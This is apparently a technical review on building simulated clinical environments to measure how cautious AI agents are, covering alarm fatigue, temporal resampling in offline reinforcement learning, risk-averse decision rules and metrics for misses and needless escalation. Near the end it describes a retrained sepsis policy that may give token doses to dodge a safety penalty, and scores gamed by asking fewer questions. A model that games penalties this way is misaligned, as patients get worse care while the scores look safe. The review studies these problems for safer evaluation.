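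False alarms are so frequent on real wards that leaving them out of a simulation changes the task. Monitors in three Swedish emergency departments raised 396,011 alarms in two months, according to *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*. About 85% were technical alarms, which signal an equipment problem such as a loose sensor. The two busier departments averaged one alarm every 30 seconds. In intensive care, *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of alarms call for any intervention, and *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* cites estimates that 72% to 99% need none.

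An agent that calls a clinician at every alarm will score well in a simulator where every alarm is genuine. The same agent would make about 960 calls in an eight-hour shift in one of the busier Swedish departments. Because the estimates vary so much between wards and definitions, a designer should try several false-alarm rates.

### Replaying a recorded stay and simulating one

A designer can avoid inventing noise and gaps by replaying a recorded stay. The program shows the agent the recorded monitor readings hour by hour, and the agent's actions don't change them. In a simulation, the agent's action changes the patient's next state and therefore the next reading.

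Suppose a recorded patient began bleeding at three o'clock, a nurse called the surgeon at four, and the surgeon's treatment restored the patient's blood pressure by six. An agent tested on this recording sees the same events whatever it does. If it waits all night, the pressure still recovers, so waiting looks harmless. Calling the surgeon at three looks useless because the patient still gets worse for another hour.

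Replay is better suited to judging one decision at a time, such as whether an agent notices that a patient is getting worse. *RealICU* (2026) divides recorded intensive-care stays into windows. An evaluator model with access to the whole stay assesses the patient's condition in each window, the risks ahead and the actions clinicians took. An agent's assessments can then be compared with the evaluator's, but the patient doesn't respond to the agent's actions.

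Replay also cannot supply a result when an agent orders a test that nobody performed. Many benchmarks have a model make up the result, often after showing it the final diagnosis. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, used records of 27,489 emergency admissions to check whether this reveals the diagnosis to the agent. They trained classifiers on real laboratory results and measured how well these could recover the diagnosis from simulated ones. Telling the simulator the diagnosis made almost no difference. The larger problem was that simulated results were less informative than real ones. General-purpose language models prompted to produce results preserved 16% to 62% of the diagnostic signal, and models trained on records preserved 70% to 84%. In an environment with weakened test results, an agent that checks before acting takes on the burden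 of testing but learns less than it would in a hospital.

The case descriptions did contain hindsight. Four language models named the right diagnostic group in 25.4% of cases when they read only what was on record at arrival, 39.7% when they read summaries of the kind benchmarks use, and 45.3% when they read histories from discharge notes. Deleting the names of diagnoses did not change the gap. The records contain no doctor's notes from the time of arrival, so some of the extra information may have been available at the bedside. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. In a study of caution, a description written after the diagnosis removes some of the uncertainty that should make an agent hesitate. An agent that commits early may then look efficient when it would have been reckless with the information available at arrival.

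### The interval between decisions

The time between decisions determines how long an agent must wait to correct a mistake. An agent that can change an infusion every ten minutes can try a higher dose and reverse it at the next decision, but one that may have to wait two hours needs a dose that is safe for that long.

In two of their diabetes scenarios, Li and colleagues varied the time between decisions from 15 to 120 minutes and how much the agent knew about meals and other events. They scored glucose control from 0 to 100. In a scenario with a leaking pump, an agent that received only device data scored 52 when it decided every two hours and 62 when it decided every 15 minutes. With hourly decisions, adding meal records and written descriptions of events raised the score from 55 to 98. Once the agent had that information, deciding more often brought no clear benefit. They ran each combination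 only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but the gain from information is large. Frequent decisions seem to matter most when the agent can't see what is causing the problem.

Most clinical policies come from stored records, in which clinicians act within minutes of an emergency and then leave a stable patient alone for hours. Researchers usually replace this irregular timing with equal blocks of time, a step known as resampling or binning. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 studies of sepsis treatment, ten of which used only four-hour blocks.

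Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how grouping records into time blocks affects real data. They took the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin and found every case in which a clinician raised the dose after a high glucose reading, or lowered or stopped it after a low one. They then divided the records into blocks of one to four hours and, following recommended practice, paired the average dose in each block with the average glucose in the block before. If they had averaged both over the same block, the glucose average could have included readings already affected by the dose it was supposed to explain.

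The recommended practice can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a nurse measures low glucose at 10:40 and stops the insulin at 10:48. With one-hour blocks, the data link the stop to the glucose between 9:00 and 10:00, which may have been normal. The low reading belongs to the block from 10:00 to 11:00, so it appears to result from stopping the insulin. More than 70% of the pairs fell within a single block and were reversed this way, and the share rose with longer blocks.

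A rough calculation shows why the figure is so high. Clinicians typically raised the dose 14 minutes after a high reading. If the reading is equally likely to come at any point in an hour, the chance that both fall in the same one-hour block is 46 in 60, or about 77%. After low readings, the typical delay was 8 minutes, which gives about 87%. The faster clinicians respond, the more often resampling reverses cause and effect. To an agent learning from these data, clinicians would appear to stop insulin for no reason and low glucose would appear to follow, as if stopping insulin had caused it.

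Averaging also hid many dangerous episodes. Readings of 60 and 140 mg/dl in the same block average 100, which is normal, although the 60 is low enough to need treatment. Blocks also often merged several dose changes into one dose that no clinician had chosen.

### A simulated trial of resampling

Frost and colleagues tested how an agent trained on data distorted by resampling would affect patients, which records alone can't show. They ran a trial on 30 virtual patients from the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. Eighteen were used for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. The simulator moved forward in ten-minute steps for up to 48 hours, and an episode ended early if glucose fell below 10 or rose above 600 mg/dl. The agent saw current glucose, the insulin rate, the time of day and recent carbohydrate intake, and it set a new insulin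 rate. In the irregular version, each new rate lasted for a random time between ten minutes and two hours.

To create records to learn from, the team first trained an agent in the simulator and stopped at a version with about 70% to 80% of its best performance. This agent stood in for a competent but imperfect clinician. Its decisions produced a data set of 10 million steps, which the team prepared in four ways. The raw version kept the true time between decisions. The ten-minute version treated every step as a new decision, so an insulin rate held for an hour became six separate choices. The other two versions averaged the data over two-hour and four-hour blocks.

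They trained three offline reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from stored data without further practice, 50 times each on every version of the data. Behavioural cloning imitates the recorded decisions, while implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning try to improve on them but stay close to them. The resulting agents then treated the six test patients in the simulator.

Both Q-learning algorithms did best with raw data and clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. Their scores fell with ten-minute data, again with two-hour blocks and again with four-hour blocks. Every agent trained on four-hour data did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions it had learned from, and these agents scored up to 60% lower than those trained on raw data. Of the agents trained on resampled data, only implicit Q-learning with ten-minute data beat the simulated clinician, and it did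 so only modestly.

The ten-minute version contained no averaged readings, so its failure has a different explanation. An agent trained on it learns to choose doses that can be corrected ten minutes later, and such a dose can do harm if the next decision comes after two hours. These agents also did worse than expected in a version of the simulator that allowed a decision every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that small errors built up, since each of the twelve decisions in two hours could move the patient into a condition missing from the training data.

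The average score is an imperfect guide to caution. The reward function weights points gained in the target range ten times as heavily as points lost outside it, with a separate penalty of 10,000 for ending an episode early. The summary score also leaves out the best and worst quarters of the training runs. The rate of early endings is a better measure of caution. With behavioural cloning on the two-hour and four-hour data, nearly every episode ended early. For the two Q-learning algorithms, early endings tended to be most common with the two-hour and four-hour data and least common with the ten-minute data, even though the raw data gave the best average scores.

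### Why the retrospective check missed the problem

A hospital could not test these agents on patients first, so it would probably rely on retrospective evaluation. Frost and colleagues therefore applied fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method, to every agent. This method trains a second model to predict the total reward an agent will collect. For each state and action, the prediction is the recorded reward plus the model's own prediction for the next recorded state, assuming the agent chooses all later actions.

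With raw or ten-minute data, the method's predicted returns for the two Q-learning algorithms were reasonably accurate. With two-hour and four-hour data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved in the simulator, where these agents matched the simulated clinician or did worse.

The evaluation failed because its model was trained on the same resampled data as the agent. If those data make a harmful dose look effective, the agent learns to choose it and the evaluation model learns to predict a good result. The model's predictions were still far too optimistic when the team applied it to the starting states of the six test patients. Only the simulator exposed the error, because its equations calculated the effect of each dose independently of the training data. A simulator built by counting transitions between four-hour blocks, such as ICU-Sepsis, might not have exposed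 it, since its transition table could contain similar distortions.

Before the diabetes trial, Frost and colleagues tried the method in LavaGap, a gridworld in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. In the first version of *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), they say they chose it because its simplicity would make any effect of resampling easy to see. The agent sees only part of the grid. It can move forward, turn or do nothing, and it earns 1 point for reaching the goal and none for touching lava or running out of time. In the irregular version, each choice lasts for either one or three steps, so moving forward can be safe for one step but fatal for three. To imitate resampling, the team kept only every second step of the data.

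Only agents trained on the raw data beat the agent that had generated the data, and those trained on the thinned data did worst. Since a gridworld has no physiology, this suggests that the handling of time caused the damage, not some peculiarity of the diabetes equations. The gridworld matched the diabetes simulator in the overall pattern but not in every detail. One algorithm trained on step-by-step data beat the baseline in the simulator, but none did in the gridworld.

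The size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals. Frost and colleagues note that their simulated patients have few measurements, so averaging may destroy more useful information than it would in a full hospital record. They drew the decision times at random, regardless of the patient's condition, while real clinicians return sooner to a patient who worries them. Decisions were about 65 minutes apart on average, so a four-hour block merged nearly four of them. Where clinicians change treatment less often, the same block would probably do less damage. Frost and colleagues also did not test algorithms that learn a model of the patient. They made only the decision times irregular, while glucose readings arrived every ten minutes.

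Evidence from real sepsis records is less clear. Sun and Tang trained policies on data divided into blocks of one, two, four and eight hours, then tested each policy on all four block lengths. In one set-up, the one-hour and two-hour policies did best overall, but the trend changed with the learning method. They could only evaluate the policies retrospectively, so they couldn't check their estimates against how patients would have fared under them.

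### Keeping the true time between decisions

Frost and colleagues recommend leaving each decision at its original time and using a semi-Markov decision process. An ordinary MDP has steps of fixed length. A semi-Markov process instead gives the joint probability of the next state s′ and the time Δt until the next decision:

T(s′, Δt | s, a).

The reward for a decision is the sum of the rewards collected while it is in force. Later rewards count for less, according to a discount factor γ slightly below 1. The agent learns to predict

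r + γ^Δt V(s′),

where r is that sum and V(s′) is the predicted value of the state at the next decision. In the diabetes trial, γ was 0.99 for each ten-minute step. The next state therefore counts at 99% of its value if the next decision comes after ten minutes, and at about 89% if it comes after two hours. When all intervals are equal, the formula becomes that of an ordinary MDP.

The agent learns from everything that happened while a dose was running, which is the main benefit for caution. If a high insulin rate is safe for ten minutes but dangerous for two hours, the value the agent learns for that rate reflects both outcomes, weighted by how often each occurred. The agent can then prefer a lower rate because it doesn't know when it will next be able to intervene. The simulator also needs the elapsed time, which Wang and colleagues include in MedGym because a rule without it cannot distinguish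 a short treatment from a long one. In the surgical environment, a designer could draw the wait until the next decision at random and make it shorter after an alarm.

Real records also often fail to show when a clinician looked at a patient and decided to change nothing, and a study of caution needs to include those decisions. In *Insulin4RL* (2026), Frost and Harris treat every glucose measurement as a decision. If the insulin rate stays about the same over roughly the next half hour, they record a choice to maintain it. They obtained 376,310 decisions from 12,209 intensive-care patients, all at their original times.

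Training the same algorithms on these data with fixed-step and semi-Markov timing produced different policies. Both kinds scored higher than the clinicians' decisions in retrospective evaluation, but that evaluation could not establish which would be safer for patients. Researchers could compare them directly in a simulator with irregular decision times, provided its intervals resemble those on the ward.

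## Actions, costs and the rule that makes an agent risk-averse

Even with realistic readings and timing, an environment tests caution poorly unless the designer gives the agent cautious actions and attaches a penalty to them. The agent's decision rule then determines how much weight it gives to a small chance of a large penalty.

### A price on every cautious action

The example below uses new, invented numbers and is small enough to work out by hand. Each hour, a patient has a 5% chance of deteriorating, whatever happened the hour before. An alarm sounds for 90% of deteriorating patients and 20% of stable ones. The agent hears the alarm or silence and then chooses an action:

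| Action | Cost if the patient is stable | Cost if the patient is deteriorating |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Call a clinician | 4 | 14 |
| Treat without help | 30 | 5 |

Calling a clinician subtracts 4 points for the clinician's time, and another 10 if the patient is deteriorating, because the patient gets worse before the clinician arrives. Immediate treatment is best for a deteriorating patient but harms a stable one.

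The alarm sounds in 23.5% of all hours, made up of 4.5% in which the patient is deteriorating and 19% in which the patient is stable. After an alarm, the agent's belief that the patient is deteriorating is therefore 4.5/23.5, or 19.1%. After an hour without an alarm, it is 0.5/76.5, or 0.65%.

For a belief b, the expected cost is 100b for waiting, 4 + 10b for calling and 30 − 25b for treating. Calling is better than waiting once b exceeds 4/90, or 4.4%, and treating is better than calling only above 74%. An agent that minimises expected cost therefore calls after every alarm and waits otherwise. It misses the 10% of deteriorations that set off no alarm, and its mean cost is 1.89 points an hour. Calling every hour would average 4.50 points, and always waiting would average 5.00.

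Now suppose a call has no cost beyond the delay, so its costs are 0 and 10. Its expected cost, 10b, is below 100b whenever b is above zero. The best agent calls every hour and can ignore the alarm, so the test does not measure its judgement.

If the designer leaves out the call, the agent must either wait or treat, and treating has the lower expected cost only above a belief of 24%. At 19.1%, the agent waits through every alarm. An observer might call this reckless, but the agent had no moderate option.

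A fixed penalty for each call doesn't reflect that staff on a real ward may respond more slowly to a tenth call after nine needless ones. A designer can increase the penalty with each recent call, but the state must then include the number of recent calls.

### Rules that give bad outcomes more weight

Expected cost ignores how the costs are spread, so a 1% chance of losing 100 points counts the same as a certain loss of 1 point. The simplest correction adds a charge for spread:

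score = μ + λσ,

where μ is the mean cost, σ its standard deviation and λ the strength of the aversion. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-WM*, propose this score for comparing heart drugs. Their program simulates a patient's heart tracing several times after each drug and scores every tracing for risk. In the ward example, the agent starts calling after silence as well once λ passes about 0.47.

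Penalizing the standard deviation also penalizes the chance of a better-than-expected outcome. Suppose one option costs 10 points for certain, and another costs 10 points nine times in ten and nothing otherwise. The second never costs more, but its mean cost is 9 and its standard deviation is 3. With λ = 0.5 it scores 10.5, against 10 for the first, so the agent picks the certain loss.

CVaR avoids this problem by looking only at the bad end. For a cost C, its formula is

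CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + (1/α) E[max(C − ν, 0)] }.

The best ν is the cost at the edge of the worst share α, and the second term adds the average excess beyond it. CVaR ignores outcomes outside the worst share, so if two policies have the same worst 5% of outcomes, CVaR at 5% rates them equal, even if one is much worse for the other 95% of patients.

Suppose the agent applies CVaR each hour, after observing whether the alarm sounded. While its belief b that the patient is deteriorating is at most α, the worst α share of cases includes every deteriorating case, and stable cases make up the rest. Waiting then has a CVaR of 100b/α and calling has a CVaR of 4 + 10b/α, so the agent calls once b exceeds about 0.044α.

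At α = 25%, the threshold is 1.1%, which is still between 0.65% and 19.1%, so the agent behaves exactly like the expected-cost agent. At α = 5%, the threshold falls to 0.22%, and the agent calls every hour at a mean cost of 4.50. The behavior changes abruptly at α of about 15% because the agent can hold only two beliefs. Testing only α = 25% would therefore suggest that risk aversion has no effect. An alarm with several levels would produce a more gradual response.

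Risk aversion can also make an agent more aggressive. Without the option to call, CVaR at 25% gives waiting after an alarm a score of about 77 and treating a score of 30. The agent chooses the action with the lower score, so it treats after every alarm, although four in five of those patients are stable.

Exponential utility takes all outcomes into account but gives large costs rapidly growing weight:

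J = (1/η) ln E[exp(ηC)], with η > 0.

For small η, J is close to the mean plus η/2 times the variance. In the ward example, the agent begins calling every hour at η of about 0.03. At that setting, a cost of 100 gets about 20 times the weight of a cost of zero, and a cost of 200 would get about 400 times. The result therefore depends heavily on the largest cost the designer assigned. It also depends on the units, because multiplying every cost by ten makes an exponential-utility agent with the same η far more cautious, while a CVaR agent's choices stay the same.

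A designer can also keep the expected-cost rule and raise the penalty for a missed deterioration. If that penalty is more than about 620 points instead of 100, the ordinary agent calls every hour. While its belief is at most 5%, the CVaR agent with α = 5% chooses between waiting and calling exactly as an expected-cost agent with a penalty of 1,810 points would. Someone who sees only the actions therefore cannot tell whether an agent is risk-averse or has a larger penalty for harm. To show that the rule makes the difference, an experimenter has to change the rule and keep the costs fixed.

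*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) combines a large penalty with hard limits. The insulin controller gets a reward of −15,000 when glucose falls to 39 mg/dl or below, but about +640 at 40 mg/dl. That 1 mg/dl difference is much smaller than the usual error of a glucose sensor, and the penalty does not apply to near misses. A separate layer of ordinary code caps active insulin and blocks extra doses when glucose is dropping fast towards a low.

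Such limits also hide the agent's original choice, so an experimenter measuring its caution should record both the proposed and the delivered dose.

### Applying the rule before or after the alarm

So far, the CVaR agent has chosen its action after observing whether the alarm sounds. It could instead choose a whole policy in advance. If it calls only after an alarm, in a given hour it loses 100 points with probability 0.5%, 14 points with probability 4.5%, 4 points with probability 19% and nothing otherwise. The average loss in the worst 25% of hours is 7.56 points. If it calls every hour, it loses 14 points with probability 5% and 4 points with probability 95%, so the average loss in the worst 25% is 6.0 points. The agent that decides in advance therefore prefers to call every hour, even though α, the patient and the point values are the same as before.

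This is because calls already fill the worst quarter of outcomes. Calling every hour adds many 4-point costs, but nearly all of them fall outside that quarter, so CVaR excludes them. Preventing a 100-point miss, by contrast, counts in full. Once the agent has heard silence, however, it waits under the same rule and the same α.

An agent that reconsiders will therefore abandon its own plan. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as time consistent if, at every stage and given everything that has happened, the rest of the policy is still optimal. The plan to call every hour is not time consistent, because the rest of it is no longer optimal once the alarm stays silent.

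The agent's preference also depends on the length of the period. If it applies CVaR at 25% to the total cost of 24 independent hours, the worst quarter of days averages about 95 points for calling after alarms and about 122 for calling every hour, so the agent again prefers calling after alarms. The single-hour calculation left out most of the needless calls, but over a day hourly calls add up to at least 96 points however well the patient does.

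*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) compares three ways of using CVaR over several decisions. A fixed agent applies the same α to the remaining outcomes at each decision, as the hour-by-hour agent does. A precommitted agent applies α once at the start and later adjusts it so that its choices still fit the original plan. A nested agent works backwards, at each step taking the CVaR of the CVaR values that follow. In one example, with α = 10%, the nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5.

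The nested version is stricter because it assumes bad luck at every step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives a two-step case in which the worst half of runs cost either 2 or 4. The 50% CVaR of the total cost is 3. Applying CVaR at each step gives 4, the total when the costly transition happens both times.

Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the nested version for clinical treatment planning. Written for rewards, where higher is better, their rule is

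Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + CVaR_α[V(s′)],

where V(s′) is the value of the next state, computed in the same way. They argue that CVaR of the total suits finance, where a bad result is expensive, and that the nested rule suits settings where some states are unacceptable. But its α can mislead. An agent that looks at the worst 25% at each of 24 steps can end up giving full weight to a course of events with a probability of about 4 in 10¹⁵. As α approaches zero, probabilities stop mattering and only the worst possible path counts. On the ward, such an agent would call every hour as long as the alarm had any chance of missing a deterioration.

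An experimenter also cannot always train one agent and then change its α. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) presents a small decision process for agents that judge the total cost and carry an adjusted risk level from step to step. A single policy would have to take three different actions in the same state at the same adjusted level to be optimal from starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75%. A comparison across levels of α may therefore need a separately computed policy for each. A study that reports only "CVaR at 25%" has not fully specified its agent, because readers also need to know when the agent applied the rule and over what period.

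### Chance in the patient and ignorance of the patient

All these rules depend only on the probabilities of different costs, not on where the uncertainty comes from. For example, two patients might each have a 19.1% chance of a 100-point cost if the agent waits. The first is the patient after an alarm, who is either already deteriorating or stable, and the agent doesn't know which. The agent knows everything about the second patient, but the illness worsens by chance in 19.1% of such patients.

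Every rule gives waiting the same score in both cases, but a blood test is useful in only one of them. With a perfect, immediate test, the agent could treat the first patient only if they were deteriorating, for a penalty of 5 points, and otherwise wait with no penalty. The average penalty would be about 1 point, compared with 5.9 for calling, so the test is worth almost 5 points. For the second patient it is worth nothing, because it would reveal nothing new. An environment that offers a test with a points penalty can therefore show whether an agent tests when the result would help or simply whenever the stakes are high.

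The agent is also uncertain about how illness and treatment work because its training data is limited. Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, separate this "epistemic" uncertainty from "aleatoric" uncertainty, the randomness of the world. Their agent predicts a range of possible returns. The spread within the average prediction measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between plausible versions of the trained network measures epistemic uncertainty.

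Both measures were checked in gridworlds where the right answer was known. In a 7 × 7 grid without randomness, the training data included almost no examples from the central cell, and the measure of ignorance rose there. In a second grid, wind pushed the agent off a cliff with 20% probability. The measure of randomness was highest where the wind could do the most damage, and it fell as the agent neared the goal. In a sepsis model with 752 states, the measure of ignorance was highest in the states with the fewest visits.

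These results are sensible for the measures, but the study did not test whether an agent using them would treat patients more safely. The method also has no separate category for the 19.1% doubt about the patient after the alarm. A blood test could settle that doubt, but more training data would not remove it, so it would look like randomness. The score in *ECG-WM* has the opposite problem. Repeated samples from one trained model show the variation the model has learned, and they may agree closely about a drug it has hardly seen.

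### Avoiding states from which nobody recovers

Some designers look for dead-ends instead of weighing costs. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. A patient can spend many hours in a dead-end before dying, so a rule triggered only by imminent death would react too late.

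To find dead-ends, they train a value function Q_D with a reward of −1 for a death and zero for everything else. With optimal later treatment, −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a in state s. It equals −1 × Q_D = 1 for every treatment in a dead-end. Their safety rule limits how often a policy π may choose a treatment:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

If a treatment leaves the patient with at least an 80% chance of death, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. A second function, trained with a reward of +1 for recovery, confirms the warnings.

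The rule has gaps that matter for a test of caution. It allows a deadly treatment one time in five, even when a safe one is available. In a dead-end it forbids every treatment, so it doesn't specify what the agent should do, including whether to call someone. It also doesn't account for the burden of false warnings or any harm short of death.

Life-Gate, the toy world in the same paper, is a grid with life gates, death gates and a region of dead-ends. Once the agent enters that region, it drifts to a death gate after a random number of steps, though it must still choose an action at each step. The designers know where the region is, so they can check the results. Once training was more than 90% complete, thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 on the two functions separated dead-ends from most other states, with a few errors.

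No such check exists for real patients. Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Among patients in the test set who died, 32.6% stayed under the more serious of two warnings for over eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. The warnings track mortality, but nobody can tell from the records whether a different treatment would also have failed, which is what makes a state a dead-end. The data were also averaged over four-hour periods, and clinicians outside the team had not reviewed the treatments the method advised against.

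Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combined dead-ends with CVaR. Their method predicts a range of possible returns and raises a warning when the average of the worst share falls below a threshold. In Life-Gate, they ran two deliberately bad policies 10,000 times, and the new method raised warnings roughly three steps earlier than the old one. The two methods used different thresholds, −0.5 and −0.15, chosen to limit false warnings.

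On a newer set of sepsis records, the AUC for telling patients who died from survivors rose from 0.66 with the old method to 0.79 with the new one. CVaR may account for only part of this gain, because the team also added a penalty that stops the network from overrating treatments missing from the data, and that penalty alone raised the old method's AUC to 0.77. The new method's warnings came earlier by about as much for survivors as for patients who died, so some patients also had earlier false alarms. Whether the earlier warnings are worth these false alarms depends on how heavily a call is penalized.

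### Risk-averse learners on simulated patients

An experimenter who can compute the risk-averse optimum can check whether a learner reaches it. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, began with a problem where this is possible, a chain of 25 states in which an agent decides when to replace a machine. The policy with the lowest expected cost never replaces it. Their learner quickly found the best policy for CVaR at 25%, which replaces the machine in the last state to avoid a highly variable loss.

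Keramati and colleagues then used simulated patients with HIV and type 1 diabetes. The original HIV simulator was deterministic, so the same drugs always produced the same course of illness. With only one possible outcome, the average of the worst 25% of outcomes equals the overall average, and a risk-averse agent has no reason to behave differently from one that maximizes the overall average. The researchers therefore had to add random variation to the drugs' effectiveness. In the diabetes simulator, they varied the insulin dose and delayed some injections at random.

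The diabetes test was more careful than many because the team tuned the learner on one simulated adult and tested it on three others. During training, the new learner had a smaller share of episodes with severely high or low blood glucose than the comparison agent: 4.2% against 11.2% in one adult, 1.4% against 2.3% in the second and 1.7% against 3.3% in the third. Both agents aimed for CVaR at 25%, but they explored differently. The new learner favoured actions it had tried less often, while the other sometimes acted at random. The result shows that better exploration finds a risk-averse policy sooner and with less harm during training. It doesn't show that CVaR is safer than expected cost, because the study included no expected-cost agent on these patients.

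A more recent experiment does make that comparison, but on much less evidence. In *Beyond Expectation*, Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with exponential utility in Simglucose, the open diabetes simulator. The agent saw only the current glucose level, with no information about meals or insulin already at work, and trained for 100 episodes of at most 200 steps. The team wrote the rule in terms of rewards, with a negative risk parameter β making the agent risk-averse, and set β to −0.01.

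They show the result for one adult profile out of the simulator's 30. The risk-averse agent kept glucose stable, while a risk-neutral agent swung between extremes and drove glucose towards zero, which would be fatal. They report that risk-neutral and risk-seeking versions of their own method also gave too much insulin, but do not say how often any agent caused dangerously low glucose. One profile is not enough to show how often the risk-averse agent would fail.

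The risk-neutral agent in the comparison also used a different algorithm, soft actor-critic. To make the methods comparable, the team reduced it to a linear value estimate and stopped it from reusing past experience, which it normally relies on. These changes may have contributed to its collapse as much as its risk neutrality did. The team ran a cleaner comparison, changing only β, in a gridworld with a cliff, where the average route took 17.0 steps at β = −0.01, 15.45 at zero and 15.0 at +0.01.

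Even there, the exponential formula may not explain the behaviour. The team replaced it with an approximation to make learning practical. By their own analysis, once the agent has an accurate model of what happens next, the approximation amounts to ordinary averaging plus a term for how unpredictable the next state is. For a negative β, that term becomes a bonus for unpredictability, when for a cautious agent it should be a penalty. In a small enough environment, an experimenter could compute the exact exponential-utility policy and check whether the trained agent matches it.

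### Safety penalties for the AI Clinician

Researchers have tested penalties on the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system trained on real patient data to recommend fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis. Its original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) worked with clinicians to define four hazardous decisions. Two were failures to treat, such as giving no vasopressor and almost no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. The other two were overdoses, such as giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

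They subtracted 30 points whenever a decision in the records met one of these definitions, then retrained the system. They had found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the policy. Clinicians had made hazardous decisions at 21,489 of the 984,269 points in the data, or 2.2%. The original system chose hazardous decisions at 20,079 points and the retrained one at 18,929 (1.9%), a reduction of about 6%. A hard limit would have prevented all of these choices, but it would also have blocked them for the unusual patients for whom they are right.

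Such patients may be common. At more than half of the points with very low blood pressure, clinicians had given no vasopressor and little or no fluid. Festor and colleagues suggest that some of these patients were otherwise fairly well, and that others were near the end of life but had not been filtered out. If so, the penalty discourages some good care.

The effect on survival is unknown. In retrospective evaluation, the policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with about 0 for the clinicians. University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a blog post by two members of the team, describes this as maintaining great performance in terms of expected survival. But the new value includes the new penalties, which account for some of the drop, so the drop doesn't show whether survival changed. According to the paper, the team did not assess what happened to patients after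 safe or unsafe decisions.

The retrained system recommended low doses of vasopressor more often. This may be better treatment for patients with untreated low blood pressure, but it is also the easiest way to avoid the penalty, since even the smallest dose doesn't count as giving none. Counting hazardous decisions can't distinguish between these explanations, but a simulated patient whose blood pressure responded to the dose could, because a token dose would leave the pressure low.

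## Measuring caution without being misled

Any single measure of caution can mislead, as the count of the AI Clinician's hazardous decisions can. An experimenter needs several measures that are hard to score well on at the same time to distinguish a cautious agent from a reckless one, or from one that calls for help over everything.

### Why average reward is not enough

Average reward weights each type of patient by its share of the test. Suppose 2 in every 60 patients are high-risk, and an agent's average reward for them falls by 0.30 points. Its overall average falls by only 0.01. If each question carries a penalty of 0.03 points, the agent can recover that loss by asking one fewer question for every third patient. Its overall average is then unchanged, although it treats high-risk patients much worse.

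Accuracy has the same fault. In the earlier ward example, a patient deteriorates in 5% of hours, and an alarm sounds for 90% of deteriorating patients and 20% of stable ones. Over 1,000 hours, three simple policies would produce these results on average:

| Policy | Deteriorations missed | Needless calls | Correct decisions | Calls per deterioration caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never call | 50 of 50 | 0 | 95% | none caught |
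| Always call | 0 of 50 | 950 | 5% | 20 |
| Call after an alarm | 5 of 50 | 190 | 80.5% | 5.2 |

Never calling is the most accurate policy and makes no needless calls, while always calling misses nothing. Neither policy is useful on a ward. Calling after an alarm looks sensible only when readers can compare the policies on both misses and needless calls.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in testing agents whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect. An agent that ends every episode immediately never breaks a safety limit, but it is useless. The paper therefore counts an episode as a failure if the agent misses its goal or exceeds its safety limit. This measure catches both idle and reckless agents but doesn't distinguish between them, so a study of caution should also report the two kinds of failure separately.

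### What to count

A missed emergency is a case in which a patient needs urgent help and the agent doesn't escalate in time. The experimenter has to set the time limit in advance, because otherwise a call made six hours after a bleed begins could still count as an escalation. In triage, where the agent rates how urgent a case is, the equivalent error is under-triage, and its size matters as well as its frequency. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compares two AI triage systems on 10,030 emergency cases, using a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Under-triage mainly affected level 1 patients. When one system under-triaged these patients, it was almost always off by a single level, while the other system rated 45.1% of them level 3 or less urgent.

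Needless escalation means calling a clinician or choosing an emergency action for a patient who doesn't need it. In real cases, the number of needless escalations depends on who decides what the patient needed. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 17 cases in which a remote-monitoring agent had rated the patient as far more urgent than the reference label. One agreed with the agent in 15 cases and the other in 16.

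A simulator shows the patient's true condition, but a call can be needless in hindsight and still be the right decision. In the ward example, all 190 of the third policy's needless calls came after an alarm, when the patient had a 19.1% chance of deteriorating and calling had the lowest expected cost. A fairer measure counts unsupported escalations, which are calls the oracle would not have made with the same information. The third policy makes none, while the policy of always calling makes 765, one for every hour without an alarm.

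Alert burden is the number of calls staff must answer, usually per patient per day. *P-WIN deployment*, which describes a warning model running live in a children's intensive-care unit, reports alert burden, the share of emergencies caught and the share of alerts that were true. An alert counts as true if an emergency follows 1 to 24 hours later, so ten alerts in that window before one emergency count as ten true alerts. The share of true alerts can therefore be high even when staff must answer many repeated alerts for the same emergency.

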